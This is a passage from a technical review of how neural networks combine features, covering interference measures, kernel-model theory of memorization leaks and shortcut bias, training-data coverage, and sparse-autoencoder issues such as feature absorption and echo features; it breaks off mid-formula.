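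where aᵢ is the direction for feature i, both i and j belong to S(C), j is different from i, and |S(C)| is the number of features in the set. In words, add up each feature's overlaps with the others, take the largest total and divide it by the number of features. With two features, CI is half the size of their cosine. If the vectors for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" have a cosine of 0.6, CI is 0.3.

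The theory motivates this measure but doesn't prove that it predicts errors. According to the theorem behind the measure, a decoder can keep the error in proportion to the noise if the layer is wide enough, and the required width grows with the overlap. These conditions are sufficient, but a network may do well without meeting them. Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for linear decoders that are slightly off. For two features, however, the factor that depends on overlap rises only from 1 to 1.41 as the directions go from perpendicular to identical.

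### Toy commands

The researchers first tested the idea on SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a sequence of actions. They trained small transformers, with activation vectors of 8 to 64 dimensions, on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands. They averaged each word's activation vectors over the training commands that contained it. They then computed CI for the words in each new command and ranked the new commands from most to least interference.

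Commands with higher CI were harder. The effect was clearest in a 12-dimensional network that was trained on 4% of the commands and got 70% of the new ones right. There, the correlation between CI and a correct answer was −0.28. In most other settings where the network made a reasonable number of errors, the correlation was between −0.07 and −0.22.

Longer commands are also harder, and the formula tends to give them a higher CI. If every pair of words has a cosine of 0.4, CI is 0.2 for two words but 0.3 for four. However, the pattern generally held among commands of equal length, so length doesn't fully explain it. The pattern was weakest for two-word commands, where many of the errors were of another kind, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

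CI predicted errors better than either the words' frequency or how often they occurred together in 11 of 13 settings, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect how often words occurred in training. Lu and colleagues also trained networks on identical data with different random starting points, and tested whether each network's own vectors predicted its errors better than the other networks' vectors did. Among 75 rankings ordered from worst to best, a network's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what CI measures in this setting seems to be common to all networks trained on the same data.

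### Predicting which questions will fail

The researchers took two-hop questions from Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, added some tasks, and kept only the questions whose halves Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly. They recorded the activation vector at the last position of each half, such as "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". Because the vectors for questions of one type share a large component, they subtracted the average vector for each group of similar prompts. They then ranked the combined questions by the remaining overlap between the two halves' vectors.

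The correlation between CI and accuracy was −0.855 across bins of questions with similar CI, but only −0.21 across individual questions. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation, as with the vision-language models discussed earlier. The model failed on 78% of these questions overall. If CI is roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.21 means the model answered about 15% correctly in the half with more overlap and 29% in the other half. That difference is useful, but it leaves most of the individual failures unexplained.

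The result depends on subtracting the group averages. Without that step, questions with more overlap were slightly more likely to be answered correctly, because the groups differed in both overlap and difficulty. The expected pattern appeared within each group even before the subtraction, which makes the correction reasonable. But the correction depends on how the groups are defined, and for this model the researchers identified them by eye.

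The method extends to facts in other languages. A model may know the capital of Spain in English but fail when asked in Spanish. Lu and colleagues treated the Spanish question as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's vector from the English question and represented Spanish by the main directions in which activation vectors varied over ordinary Spanish text. CI measures how much the fact's vector overlaps with those directions. In all ten languages tested, higher CI went with more errors, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

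Such predictions would save the most work for questions asked in many languages. A thousand facts in ten languages make 10,000 questions, but ranking them requires only the thousand English questions and a sample of text in each language. Developers could then translate the questions with the highest CI first. The predictions would save little work for two-hop questions, because predicting one combined question requires running both of its halves. The method also requires some combined questions at the start, since the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which layer's vectors to compare.

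### Does the overlap cause the failures?

The result holds in more than one model. The correlation for individual two-hop questions was −0.15 in OLMo-7B and −0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. For facts in other languages, tested in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking did better than a random one in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, which had a great deal of Chinese training data and may recall facts in Chinese directly. All of these models are still fairly small, and none of them writes out its reasoning before answering.

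A more serious weakness is that Lu and colleagues never changed the overlap. Obscure facts might both have poorly separated vectors and be hard to combine, in which case overlap would predict failure without causing it. The researchers could check word frequency in SCAN, but not in the language models' training data, which is too large or not public. As with the vision-language models, a causal test would have to reduce the overlap itself.

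The vectors are also only stand-ins for features. The last activation vector of "birth year of George Orwell" contains information about Orwell, dates, the prompt's format and probably the answer. If a model goes directly from a film to its director's birth year, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found in the data that Lu and colleagues used, it may never hold the vectors for the two halves at the same time. If so, interference between them could not cause the error, although their overlap might still indicate which questions are difficult.

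Some overlap may be useful. The two halves of the question about *1984* both involve Orwell, and a shared Orwell component could help the model connect them. In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within the tenth of questions with the highest CI. Lu and colleagues suggest that features with very similar directions may reinforce each other in that group. CI does not account for the sign of each cosine or what the vectors have in common, so it cannot distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

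## How does training data decide which new combinations come out wrong?

In Lu and colleagues' tests on artificial commands, most of the factors that predicted a network's errors seemed common to all networks trained on the same data. Other researchers have tested the role of the data directly by choosing which combinations to include in training.

Suppose a network trains on red squares, blue squares and red circles but never sees a blue circle. Its vectors for the four objects might be:

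| Object | Activation vector | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | Yes |
| Red circle | (0, 2) | Yes |
| Blue circle | (2, 0.8) | No |

Standard training tends to put the final layer's boundary between squares and circles as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Here, that means an object counts as a circle if its second entry is above 1. The blue circle has 0.8, so the network classifies it as a square. Its shape is still decodable, because a probe trained on all four objects can put the boundary at 0.4 and classify every shape correctly.

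The error would disappear if the vectors were additive, so that going from a square to a circle shifted the vector by the same amount for every colour. The shift for red objects is (0, 2), which would put the blue circle at (2, 2), well above the boundary. This error is a missed part by the earlier definition, because the network misclassifies the shape, and a test on red circles would not reveal it.

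### What is left when the pair is new

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what one class of models has to do with new combinations. A kernel model has fixed features and learns only the weights that read them. Its output is

f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training example, aᵢ is its learned weight, and K is the inner product of two activation vectors, which measures how similar they are. Very wide networks behave approximately like this if training barely changes their features. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share, so a red circle is exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

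Take inputs with two components, z₁ and z₂, and let K be s₀, s₁ or s₂ when two inputs share none, one or both. Each training example then adds aᵢs₀ to the output for any input, a further aᵢ(s₁ − s₀) for each component it shares with the input, and a further aᵢ(s₂ − 2s₁ + s₀) if it shares both. Grouping these contributions, with the constant absorbed into the first term, gives

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

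The last term can give each training pair its own correction, so the model can fit any training data. For a new pair, no training example shares both components, and only

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

remains. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. With more components, the model adds up a value for each component and for each smaller combination that it saw in training.

### Memorization leak

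The remaining sum can be wrong even when the task is addition. Suppose a model has to add two numbers from −4 to 4, each represented by a symbol, and trains only on pairs in which at least one symbol stands for 0. Suppose also that it encodes each single symbol with strength 0.4 and each pair with strength 0.2.

When it starts from zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which means spreading the answer across several weights. For the training pair (3, 0), gradient descent divides the answer between f₁(3) and f₁₂(3, 0) in proportion to their strengths, giving 2 and 1.

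| Pair | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), in training | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 4), in training | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4), new | 2 | 2.67 | – | 4.67 | 7 |

The model memorises a third of each training answer as specific to that pair of symbols, so this third is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a memorization leak. It is a compositional error because a probe could still decode both symbols perfectly.

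In this family of tasks, if the numbers average to zero, the model multiplies every new sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of a single symbol and p is the number of symbols that appear with every other symbol in training. In the example, p is 1 and m is 0.67. With three such symbols, m rises to 0.86, because f₁(3) now helps to fit three training pairs while each f₁₂ still helps with only one. More copies of the same pairs would change nothing.

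A stronger code for pairs makes the leak worse, although it would also make objects that share a feature easier to tell apart. In ReLU networks with random weights, adding layers eventually strengthens the code for whole combinations, and in the limit the network becomes a look-up table of its training data.

### Shortcut bias

The second predicted error arises when part of the input happens to predict the answer in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld's example has a context and two features, each with six values. The first feature determines whether the answer is A or B in context 1, and the second feature does so in context 2. A kernel model can in principle solve this task by giving a value to each pairing of context and feature, all of which it sees in training.

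In the hardest version, training leaves out all nine feature pairs in which the first feature indicates B and the second indicates A. That leaves 27 examples per context. In context 1, the answer to 18 of them is A, so a model can ignore both features, always answer A and be right two-thirds of the time. Always answering B works equally well in context 2. But the right answer for the missing pairs is B in context 1 and A in context 2, so a model using this shortcut gets all of them wrong.

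The shortcut worked for two thirds of the training data. Kernel models that relied on it memorised the other third and got every new combination wrong, while others got every one right. The outcome depended on how strongly a model encoded pairs relative to single components. When training left out only four feature pairs, the shortcut worked for 56% of the training data, and a much wider range of models learned the rule.

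### Why same and different do not transfer

A kernel model cannot solve some tasks, however it weights its features. For example, suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model has to determine whether two items are in the same class. If it has learned that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C.

Let the right output be +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and suppose the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. Then

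f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values, f₁(A), f₁(D), f₂(C) and f₂(F). But the left side should be +2 and the right side −2. Ranking is different. If the model learns that A is above B and B above C, it can give each item a number and subtract, which is a sum of the permitted kind.

This limit does not apply to all neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained small ReLU networks from very small initial weights, which makes their features change a good deal during training, and these networks generalised. Their hidden units acquired identical weights for equivalent items, so whatever a unit learned about A and B also applied to A and C.

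### Do deep networks make the predicted errors?

To find out, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the symbols with pictures, giving handwritten digits to convolutional networks and small photographs to residual networks and Vision Transformers. They assigned each picture category a number at random, so a handwritten 7 might stand for −3.

On new pairs, the convolutional networks' answers were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The other two kinds of network followed the same pattern with more noise. The factor moved closer to 1 when training included more pairs and when the two pictures were further apart. Increasing the distance weakened the convolutional networks' code for pairs, but it had only a slight effect on the factor in Vision Transformers. In the context task, the networks scored above chance when training left out one or four feature pairs and below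 chance when it left out all nine.

The theory was less accurate on other points. It implies that a new sum between two familiar values should be no easier than one outside them, but some plain ReLU networks were perfect only on sums between familiar values. The convolutional networks' features changed substantially during training, so these networks were not kernel models, and the formula for m did not give their exact errors. It still predicted the direction of most effects, including networks' poor performance on new combinations despite fitting familiar ones well.

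### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations those images covered. They trained image classifiers to name two properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, accuracy on new combinations was 60–80 points lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images. Adding combinations improved accuracy on new ones much more than adding images did.

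The researchers also checked whether probes trained on every combination could decode the parts, and whether the vectors were additive. Coverage in the table is the share of possible combinations that appear in the classifier's training data.

| Coverage | Probe accuracy on the parts | Additive structure | Classifier accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
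| 25–75% | 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | Explains over 80% of the variance | Over 90% on most datasets |

The networks in the middle row had the same problem as the one that called a blue circle a square. A probe trained on examples of every combination could identify the parts from the networks' representations, but the networks' own classifiers, trained on only some of the combinations, often could not. The figures favor the networks because the researchers used the test data to choose the best point in training.

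Uselis and colleagues also proved that additive structure would let a linear classifier generalise from few combinations. Suppose two properties have n values each, every object's vector is exactly the sum of one vector for each property's value, and these 2n vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions. Then two training combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that gets all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80. However, the theorem assumes that the additive structure already exists, and the condition on dimensions must eventually fail as the number of values grows.

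Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also proved a kind of converse in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), for properties with two values each and linear classifiers trained on fixed vectors. If such a classifier handles every combination, and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it trained on, the vectors must be additive and the directions for different properties must be perpendicular. Real systems could generalise well without meeting the strict requirement of identical probabilities. In pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO, sums of one vector per property explained only about 40–60% of the variance that mattered for reading the properties. Models with more additive structure did better on new combinations.

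All of this applies to single objects. Additive structure helps with unfamiliar objects, but it does not solve the binding problem, because summing two objects' representations loses the information about which features belong to which object.

### Separate inputs, memorised outputs

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks generalise when they receive the parts already separated. The networks received a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate inputs, and had to draw a blurred spot at that point. Training included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in one square region of the image.

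When the researchers asked for a spot in that region, the networks typically drew several, overlaying training images that had the right x with training images that had the right y. This resembles the sum f₁ + f₂, which includes everything at the right x and everything at the right y, but the task requires only the place where the two meet. The separation of x and y also weakened from layer to layer, so separating them at the input didn't guarantee that they would stay separate.

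*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports a similar result in networks that received a list of a task's components. In the networks that failed on new tasks, a linear decoder could no longer recover the components from the deeper layers.

Two changes helped Liang and colleagues' networks handle new positions. One gave each value of x and y its own image-sized pattern and penalised complicated patterns, which pushed the network towards simple stripes. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The other change added training images of a single vertical stripe for each x and a single horizontal stripe for each y. Networks trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions, but those also trained on some spots from outside the missing region drew a spot.

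Adding stripes also reduced the amount of training data needed. To place spots accurately in an image N pixels wide, the number of training images had to grow as N³ with spots alone, but only in proportion to N with stripes as well. Doubling the width would thus require eight times as many images with spots alone, but only twice as many with stripes added. The task is very simple, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that the method would work everywhere. Few photographs isolate a property the way a stripe isolates a position.

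### How many combinations are enough?

Redhardt and colleagues found that plain networks generalised as they grew and as the number of training tasks increased. Each artificial task combined a few modules from a fixed set, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This is consistent with the finding that quadrupling the images barely helps, because Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations rather than more examples of old ones.

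They also found that the data must include every module, and that the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If red and blue objects are always squares or circles, while green and yellow ones are always triangles or stars, the data cannot show whether colour or shape is responsible for a difference between the groups. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but rare modules reduced accuracy.

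The newest controlled results are for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained these models from scratch to draw simple shapes with requested properties. The table shows how often the models got one of the two requested properties right in new combinations.

| Requested properties | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
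|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Higher coverage also meant more images in these runs, but when Sethi and colleagues fixed the total number of images for colour and shape, accuracy still rose with coverage. Adding more images per combination brought no consistent gain. Shape and count were the only pair for which coverage helped neither property. Most of the images for this pair showed touching objects, which the scoring program counts as one, so the score may exaggerate how badly the model combined shape and count.

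The percentage of combinations seen in training is a poor guide to how much coverage is enough. With a fixed number of images, Sethi and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, 59–100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Two colours would be enough under the 2025 theorem, but it applies only to networks that already have additive vectors, and these models had to learn everything from the same images.

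The number of partners may also explain a result from *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025). The robots always learned from a third of the possible commands, yet success on the rest fell from 85.1% to 29% as the vocabulary shrank. A third was 60 commands with the full vocabulary, or about ten per verb, but only 16 with the smallest, or four per verb. Conversely, a small share can be enough when there are many combinations, as it was with the SCAN commands. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), models trained on 20% of the possible objects in one dataset did as well on new objects as on familiar ones, probably because many of the objects' properties mattered little for the questions.

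Scenes with several objects come closer to the binding problem. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw scenes such as a black sphere and a red cube, and held out some of the 100 colour pairs. The more pairs they held out, the worse the models did. Still, the models handled new pairings of colours with objects better than new combinations of colour and count, and did worst on new combinations of colour and spatial relation.

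Training on many combinations does not help much when one of the values is unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar value can also cause errors in the other properties. Sethi and colleagues asked a model for familiar shapes at positions outside its training range. It got every position wrong, and its accuracy on shape fell from 100% to 32%, while its accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size did not reduce accuracy on shape or position.

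Training data for large models cannot cover every combination. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Pretraining on large collections helps. CLIP and DINO handled new combinations better than networks trained from scratch, but their accuracy still improved when the classifiers on top of them trained on more combinations. The controlled experiments suggest that a model does not need pictures of melted apples if its training data includes enough other melted things and enough other kinds of apple. Nobody has yet measured how many would be enough for photographs.

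## Do feature dictionaries show how features are combined?

The experiments on training data tested properties that researchers had chosen in advance, such as colour and shape. A sparse autoencoder does not need researchers to choose the properties, but more than one dictionary can describe the same activation vectors. If a network represents a red square by adding "red" to "square", the autoencoder may learn those two entries or a single entry for "red square".

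### Red and square, or red square?

Suppose objects come in n colours and n shapes, and each object's vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs 2n directions, two of which are active for each object, while a dictionary with one entry for each colour-shape pair needs n² directions, only one of which is active.

| Colours and shapes (n of each) | Separate entries | Combined entries |
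|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

When n is 2, the combined dictionary is no larger than the separate one and uses half as many entries per object. Many autoencoders penalise the total strength of the active entries rather than their number, but this also favours the combined dictionary. Let "red" be (1, 0) and "square" be (0, 1), so that a red square is (1, 1). Separate entries reproduce it perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A combined entry of length 1 that points along (0.71, 0.71) also reproduces it perfectly, with a strength of only 1.41.

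In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the case of n = 2. They trained tiny networks to compress four features into two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The networks stored each pair as opposite directions, as if red and blue pointed right and left, and square and circle pointed up and down. Autoencoders trained on these vectors mostly learned the four diagonals, which represent combinations such as red square. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty did not reliably prevent this.

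Anders and colleagues concede that the combinations are arguably the more natural description if the two features always occur together at equal strength, so they let the two strengths vary independently. To their surprise, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly. The penalty can explain this too. Suppose red has strength a and square has a smaller strength b. With separate entries, the penalty is a + b. With combined entries, a little "red circle" can be added to "red square" so that the square and circle partly cancel, and the penalty is 1.41a. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for separate entries and 0.94 for combined ones.

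Inputs with a single feature favor separate entries, because a lone "red" of strength a incurs a penalty of a with separate entries but 1.41a with combined ones. By the same calculation, separate entries have the lower overall penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. When Anders and colleagues raised this share to 75%, more of the autoencoders found the separate features, but some still learned combinations, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Training may get stuck on a worse solution. Adding a penalty for overlap between entries did not help, because the combined entries are as perpendicular to one another as the separate ones.

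Larger values of n should favour separate entries. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of 20 entries can cover all 100 objects if each entry represents one colour or one shape, but only 20 objects if each entry represents a combination. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to find separate features in such cases but did not test this. But real dictionaries can have millions of entries, which leaves plenty of room for common combinations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

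Combined entries can also make a network appear to bind features when it does not. If a network adds up the features in a scene, its vector for a red square and a blue circle equals "red square" plus "blue circle", and also "red circle" plus "blue square". An autoencoder limited to two active entries has to output one pair or the other, and small chance differences in training could decide which. If it output the wrong pair, this would look like a binding error, although the network never recorded which color went with which shape.

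### What one layer leaves open

Two networks could have identical activation vectors at one layer but use them differently. For example, the next layer processes colour and shape separately in one network but has a neuron for each coloured shape in the other. An autoencoder trained only on the identical activations receives the same data from both networks, so it has no basis for learning a different dictionary for each. The sparsest description of those activations need not be the one that either network uses.

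A layer may also contain patterns that no later layer uses. Suppose that in a collection of images, an object's brightness depends on its size through some complicated formula, but the network treats size and brightness as unrelated. The activation vectors will still lie along a curve, and an autoencoder may use dozens of dictionary entries to represent short stretches of it. Those entries would describe a pattern in the images that the network doesn't use in its computation. Shi and colleagues therefore treat dictionary directions as candidate estimates that need further evaluation before anyone identifies them with a network's own features.

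How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to know. Either dictionary shows that a network represents red squares. A reader who has only combined entries can still work out how redness affects a later layer by examining the effects of all the entries for red objects together. Causal interventions can then exclude entries that have no effect on the output.

These replies are reasonable, but accepting them means accepting part of the objection. If researchers must look at later layers to choose between dictionaries, the activations of one layer aren't enough to make the choice. It also isn't enough for a dictionary to preserve the information, since the raw neurons preserve it perfectly and people turned to dictionaries because they couldn't read the neurons. Interventions are weaker evidence than they seem, because intervening on a direction that is only close to the network's own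 will often have a similar effect.

The choice of dictionary can hide the cause of a compositional error. Suppose a network confuses a red square with a red circle because both use the same "red" direction. A dictionary with one entry per combination lists them as two unrelated entries, and a reader would notice the shared part only by measuring the angle between them. Training on several layers at once provides more information about the network's computation. Transcoders, for example, learn to predict a layer's output from its input. But their training also rewards sparsity, so they could still learn "red square" as a single feature where the network uses two.

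### Taking Einstein apart

Feature dictionaries do not converge on one list of basic features as they get larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the activation vectors. Reconstruction improved when the new entry supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse when the entry duplicated information already there.

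Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstruction was considerably worse on text containing the phrase. Other entries in the larger dictionaries often resembled several entries in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

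Leask and colleagues broke such entries into parts by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary itself, using 49,152 entry directions from GPT-2 as its data. It learned 2,304 simpler directions and used about four of them to rebuild each entry. The entry for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

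The second autoencoder's parts explained only 55% of the variance in the entry directions. The matching test was also fairly easy, since "German" and "scientist" are enough to distinguish Einstein from four random entries. The network may still use a direction as a single unit even if people can break it into parts. For example, the Einstein direction could lie near "scientist" because similar things have similar vectors, while later layers respond to Einstein as a whole. Still, the results undermine the hope that a large enough dictionary will list every basic feature exactly once. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, though they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

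### Entries that fail to fire

A single dictionary can also mix the two ways of describing a whole, with a general entry that covers most cases and specific entries that cover the rest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that this happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a straightforward dictionary would activate two entries for it, "short" and "starts with S". The autoencoder can activate just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry and switching off the general entry for that word. The reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss in a simple case.

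They demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the first entry stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second entry pointed along the sum of both directions. The two independent features were unaffected.

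The same thing happens in language models. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an entry fires on most words that start with S, but on "short" a separate entry for that word fires instead. The "short" entry's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main entry's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the "short" entry made the model much less likely to name the right first letter. Removing only the part perpendicular to the probe direction had no significant effect.

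Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes a case only when the general entry is completely inactive and one other entry clearly dominates. The measure also relies on removing entries, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to another position.

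Some divisions of a feature are harmless. One dictionary had separate entries for words starting with a capital L and a small l, which a reader can easily combine. Absorption is worse because it is hard to predict where an entry will fail to fire. If the "starts with S" entry does not fire on "short", a researcher might conclude that the model failed to represent the first letter, when the model did represent it and the error was only in the dictionary. Similarly, a model could appear to combine features incorrectly if the "red" entry fires for a red square but a more specific entry replaces it for a red circle.

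### Duplicate entries and hidden relations

So far, the trouble has come from how autoencoders are trained. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that a network's own way of binding features could cause two further problems. The first arises if the network adds vectors after giving each a slot, in the matrix scheme described earlier. Let x and y be the contents of two slots, each a sum of a few of the same m features:

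x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bᵢvᵢ

If A is the matrix for the second slot, the combined vector is

z = x + Ay = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢAvᵢ

When A is a random rotation in many dimensions, each Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to all the original directions. The representation therefore looks like a sum of 2m unrelated features, and a sparse autoencoder learns both vᵢ and Avᵢ for every i. Wattenberg and Viégas call the rotated copies echo features. If v₁ stands for red, the dictionary contains a separate "red" feature for each slot.

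The dictionary still records the arrangement, since the entry that fires shows which slot is red. But a reader who labels both entries "red" loses this information and may dismiss one of them as redundant. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing whether one matrix maps many entries to their apparent duplicates. If it does, the duplicates are probably echoes, and the matrix would show how to sort the dictionary by slot.

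A feature dictionary from 2023 had separate entries for prepositions in scientific text and in text about poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. If the network binds features by multiplying their vectors, m features can produce m² combinations, and many would be too rare for an autoencoder to find. If "inspiring" and "architecture" occur independently, each in one passage in a thousand, both occur in one in a million. An autoencoder might then have an entry for each word but none for "inspiring architecture", even if the network gives the combination its own direction.

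The second problem is that some relations may not have a dictionary entry. If a language model links "Alice" to "Paris" by giving both the same tag, the tag need not mean anything outside that text, because only its similarity to other tags matters. An autoencoder learns directions that recur across many texts, so it may learn nothing useful from arbitrary tags. Later evidence that tags largely encode order reduces this concern, because an entry could then stand for "second in the list". Even so, the link is a match between the tags at two positions, and an autoencoder that processes each position separately has no entry for a match. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training on the differences between vectors at two positions instead.

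They acknowledge that all of this is conjecture based on idealised networks. But they present the duplicates as a testable prediction, and the tags that later researchers studied show that at least some relations depend on comparing positions.

### Directions that predict and directions that control

Echo features could also help explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one:

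new vector = t + Ap

where t is the current word's vector, p is the previous word's, and v is the direction for toxic content. Suppose researchers train a probe on the last word of each text, and this is always a harmless word such as "the". Any toxicity must then come from the previous word, so the probe learns the direction Av. It may predict toxic continuations very well.

Suppose that 80% of the effect on the next word comes from the current word's toxicity and 20% from the previous word's. Removing Av from every vector would then leave 80% of the effect in place. To steer effectively, researchers would have to remove both v and Av, and they would have to find the right proportions by experiment because neither the probe nor the dictionary provides them.

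Ordinary overlap between features can also cause such a gap, even without duplicates. In the earlier example, the direction for "red" was (1, 0) and the direction for "square" was (0.3, 0.954). Reading red without interference from square requires a vector perpendicular to "square", such as (1, −0.314). Adding that vector to an activation vector would add 1.1 units of red but also remove a third of a unit of square. Adding red alone requires (1, 0). So a probe that predicts well but steers badly, as in the vision-language models discussed earlier, is not in itself evidence of echo features.

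### Building composition into the method

If sparsity alone does not lead to the right parts, a method can assume more about how the parts combine. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, looked for sets of directions that can be added, so that "white bird" plus "small bird" gives "small white bird". They first averaged CLIP's vectors over labelled images and subtracted the overall average. Directions for different kinds of property, such as red and sphere, were roughly perpendicular, but directions for two colours were not. The result for colours is partly due to the subtraction. If three equally long colour vectors add up to zero after it, every pair must have a cosine of −0.5, and the measured values were −0.49, −0.49 and −0.52.

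Their method, compositional concept extraction, searches for a small subspace in which the data form clear clusters, such as one for each colour. It records each cluster's centre as a direction, removes that subspace from the data and repeats the search for the next property. Removing each subspace guarantees that directions for different properties are perpendicular, but directions for the same property can overlap.

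The method's directions added up to the original vectors more accurately than those of any other unsupervised method on all three labelled datasets. On synthetic objects, its error was 3.163, compared with 3.162 for the averages from labelled images and 3.367 for ordinary dictionary learning. A second test measured how well scores for the parts predicted a combination, such as red sphere. The table gives the results on a scale where 1 is perfect.

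| Source of the directions | Coloured objects | Birds by colour and size | Statements by topic and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Compositional concept extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |

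The method's advantage on this test was clear only for the synthetic objects. On bird photographs and written statements, simpler methods did about as well or slightly better, and all the methods fell well short of the labelled averages. Users must also specify in advance how many properties to look for and how many values each one has. These numbers are known for coloured shapes but not for a language model's activations. Stein and colleagues add that the method does not distinguish "(small blue) car" from "small (blue car)". Each synthetic image contained only one object, so the results provide no evidence about binding between objects.

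### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, tie each entry to the network's own components. Besides attention, every transformer layer contains a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The researchers recorded these neurons' activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word in a text, and factored it as

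A ≈ ZY

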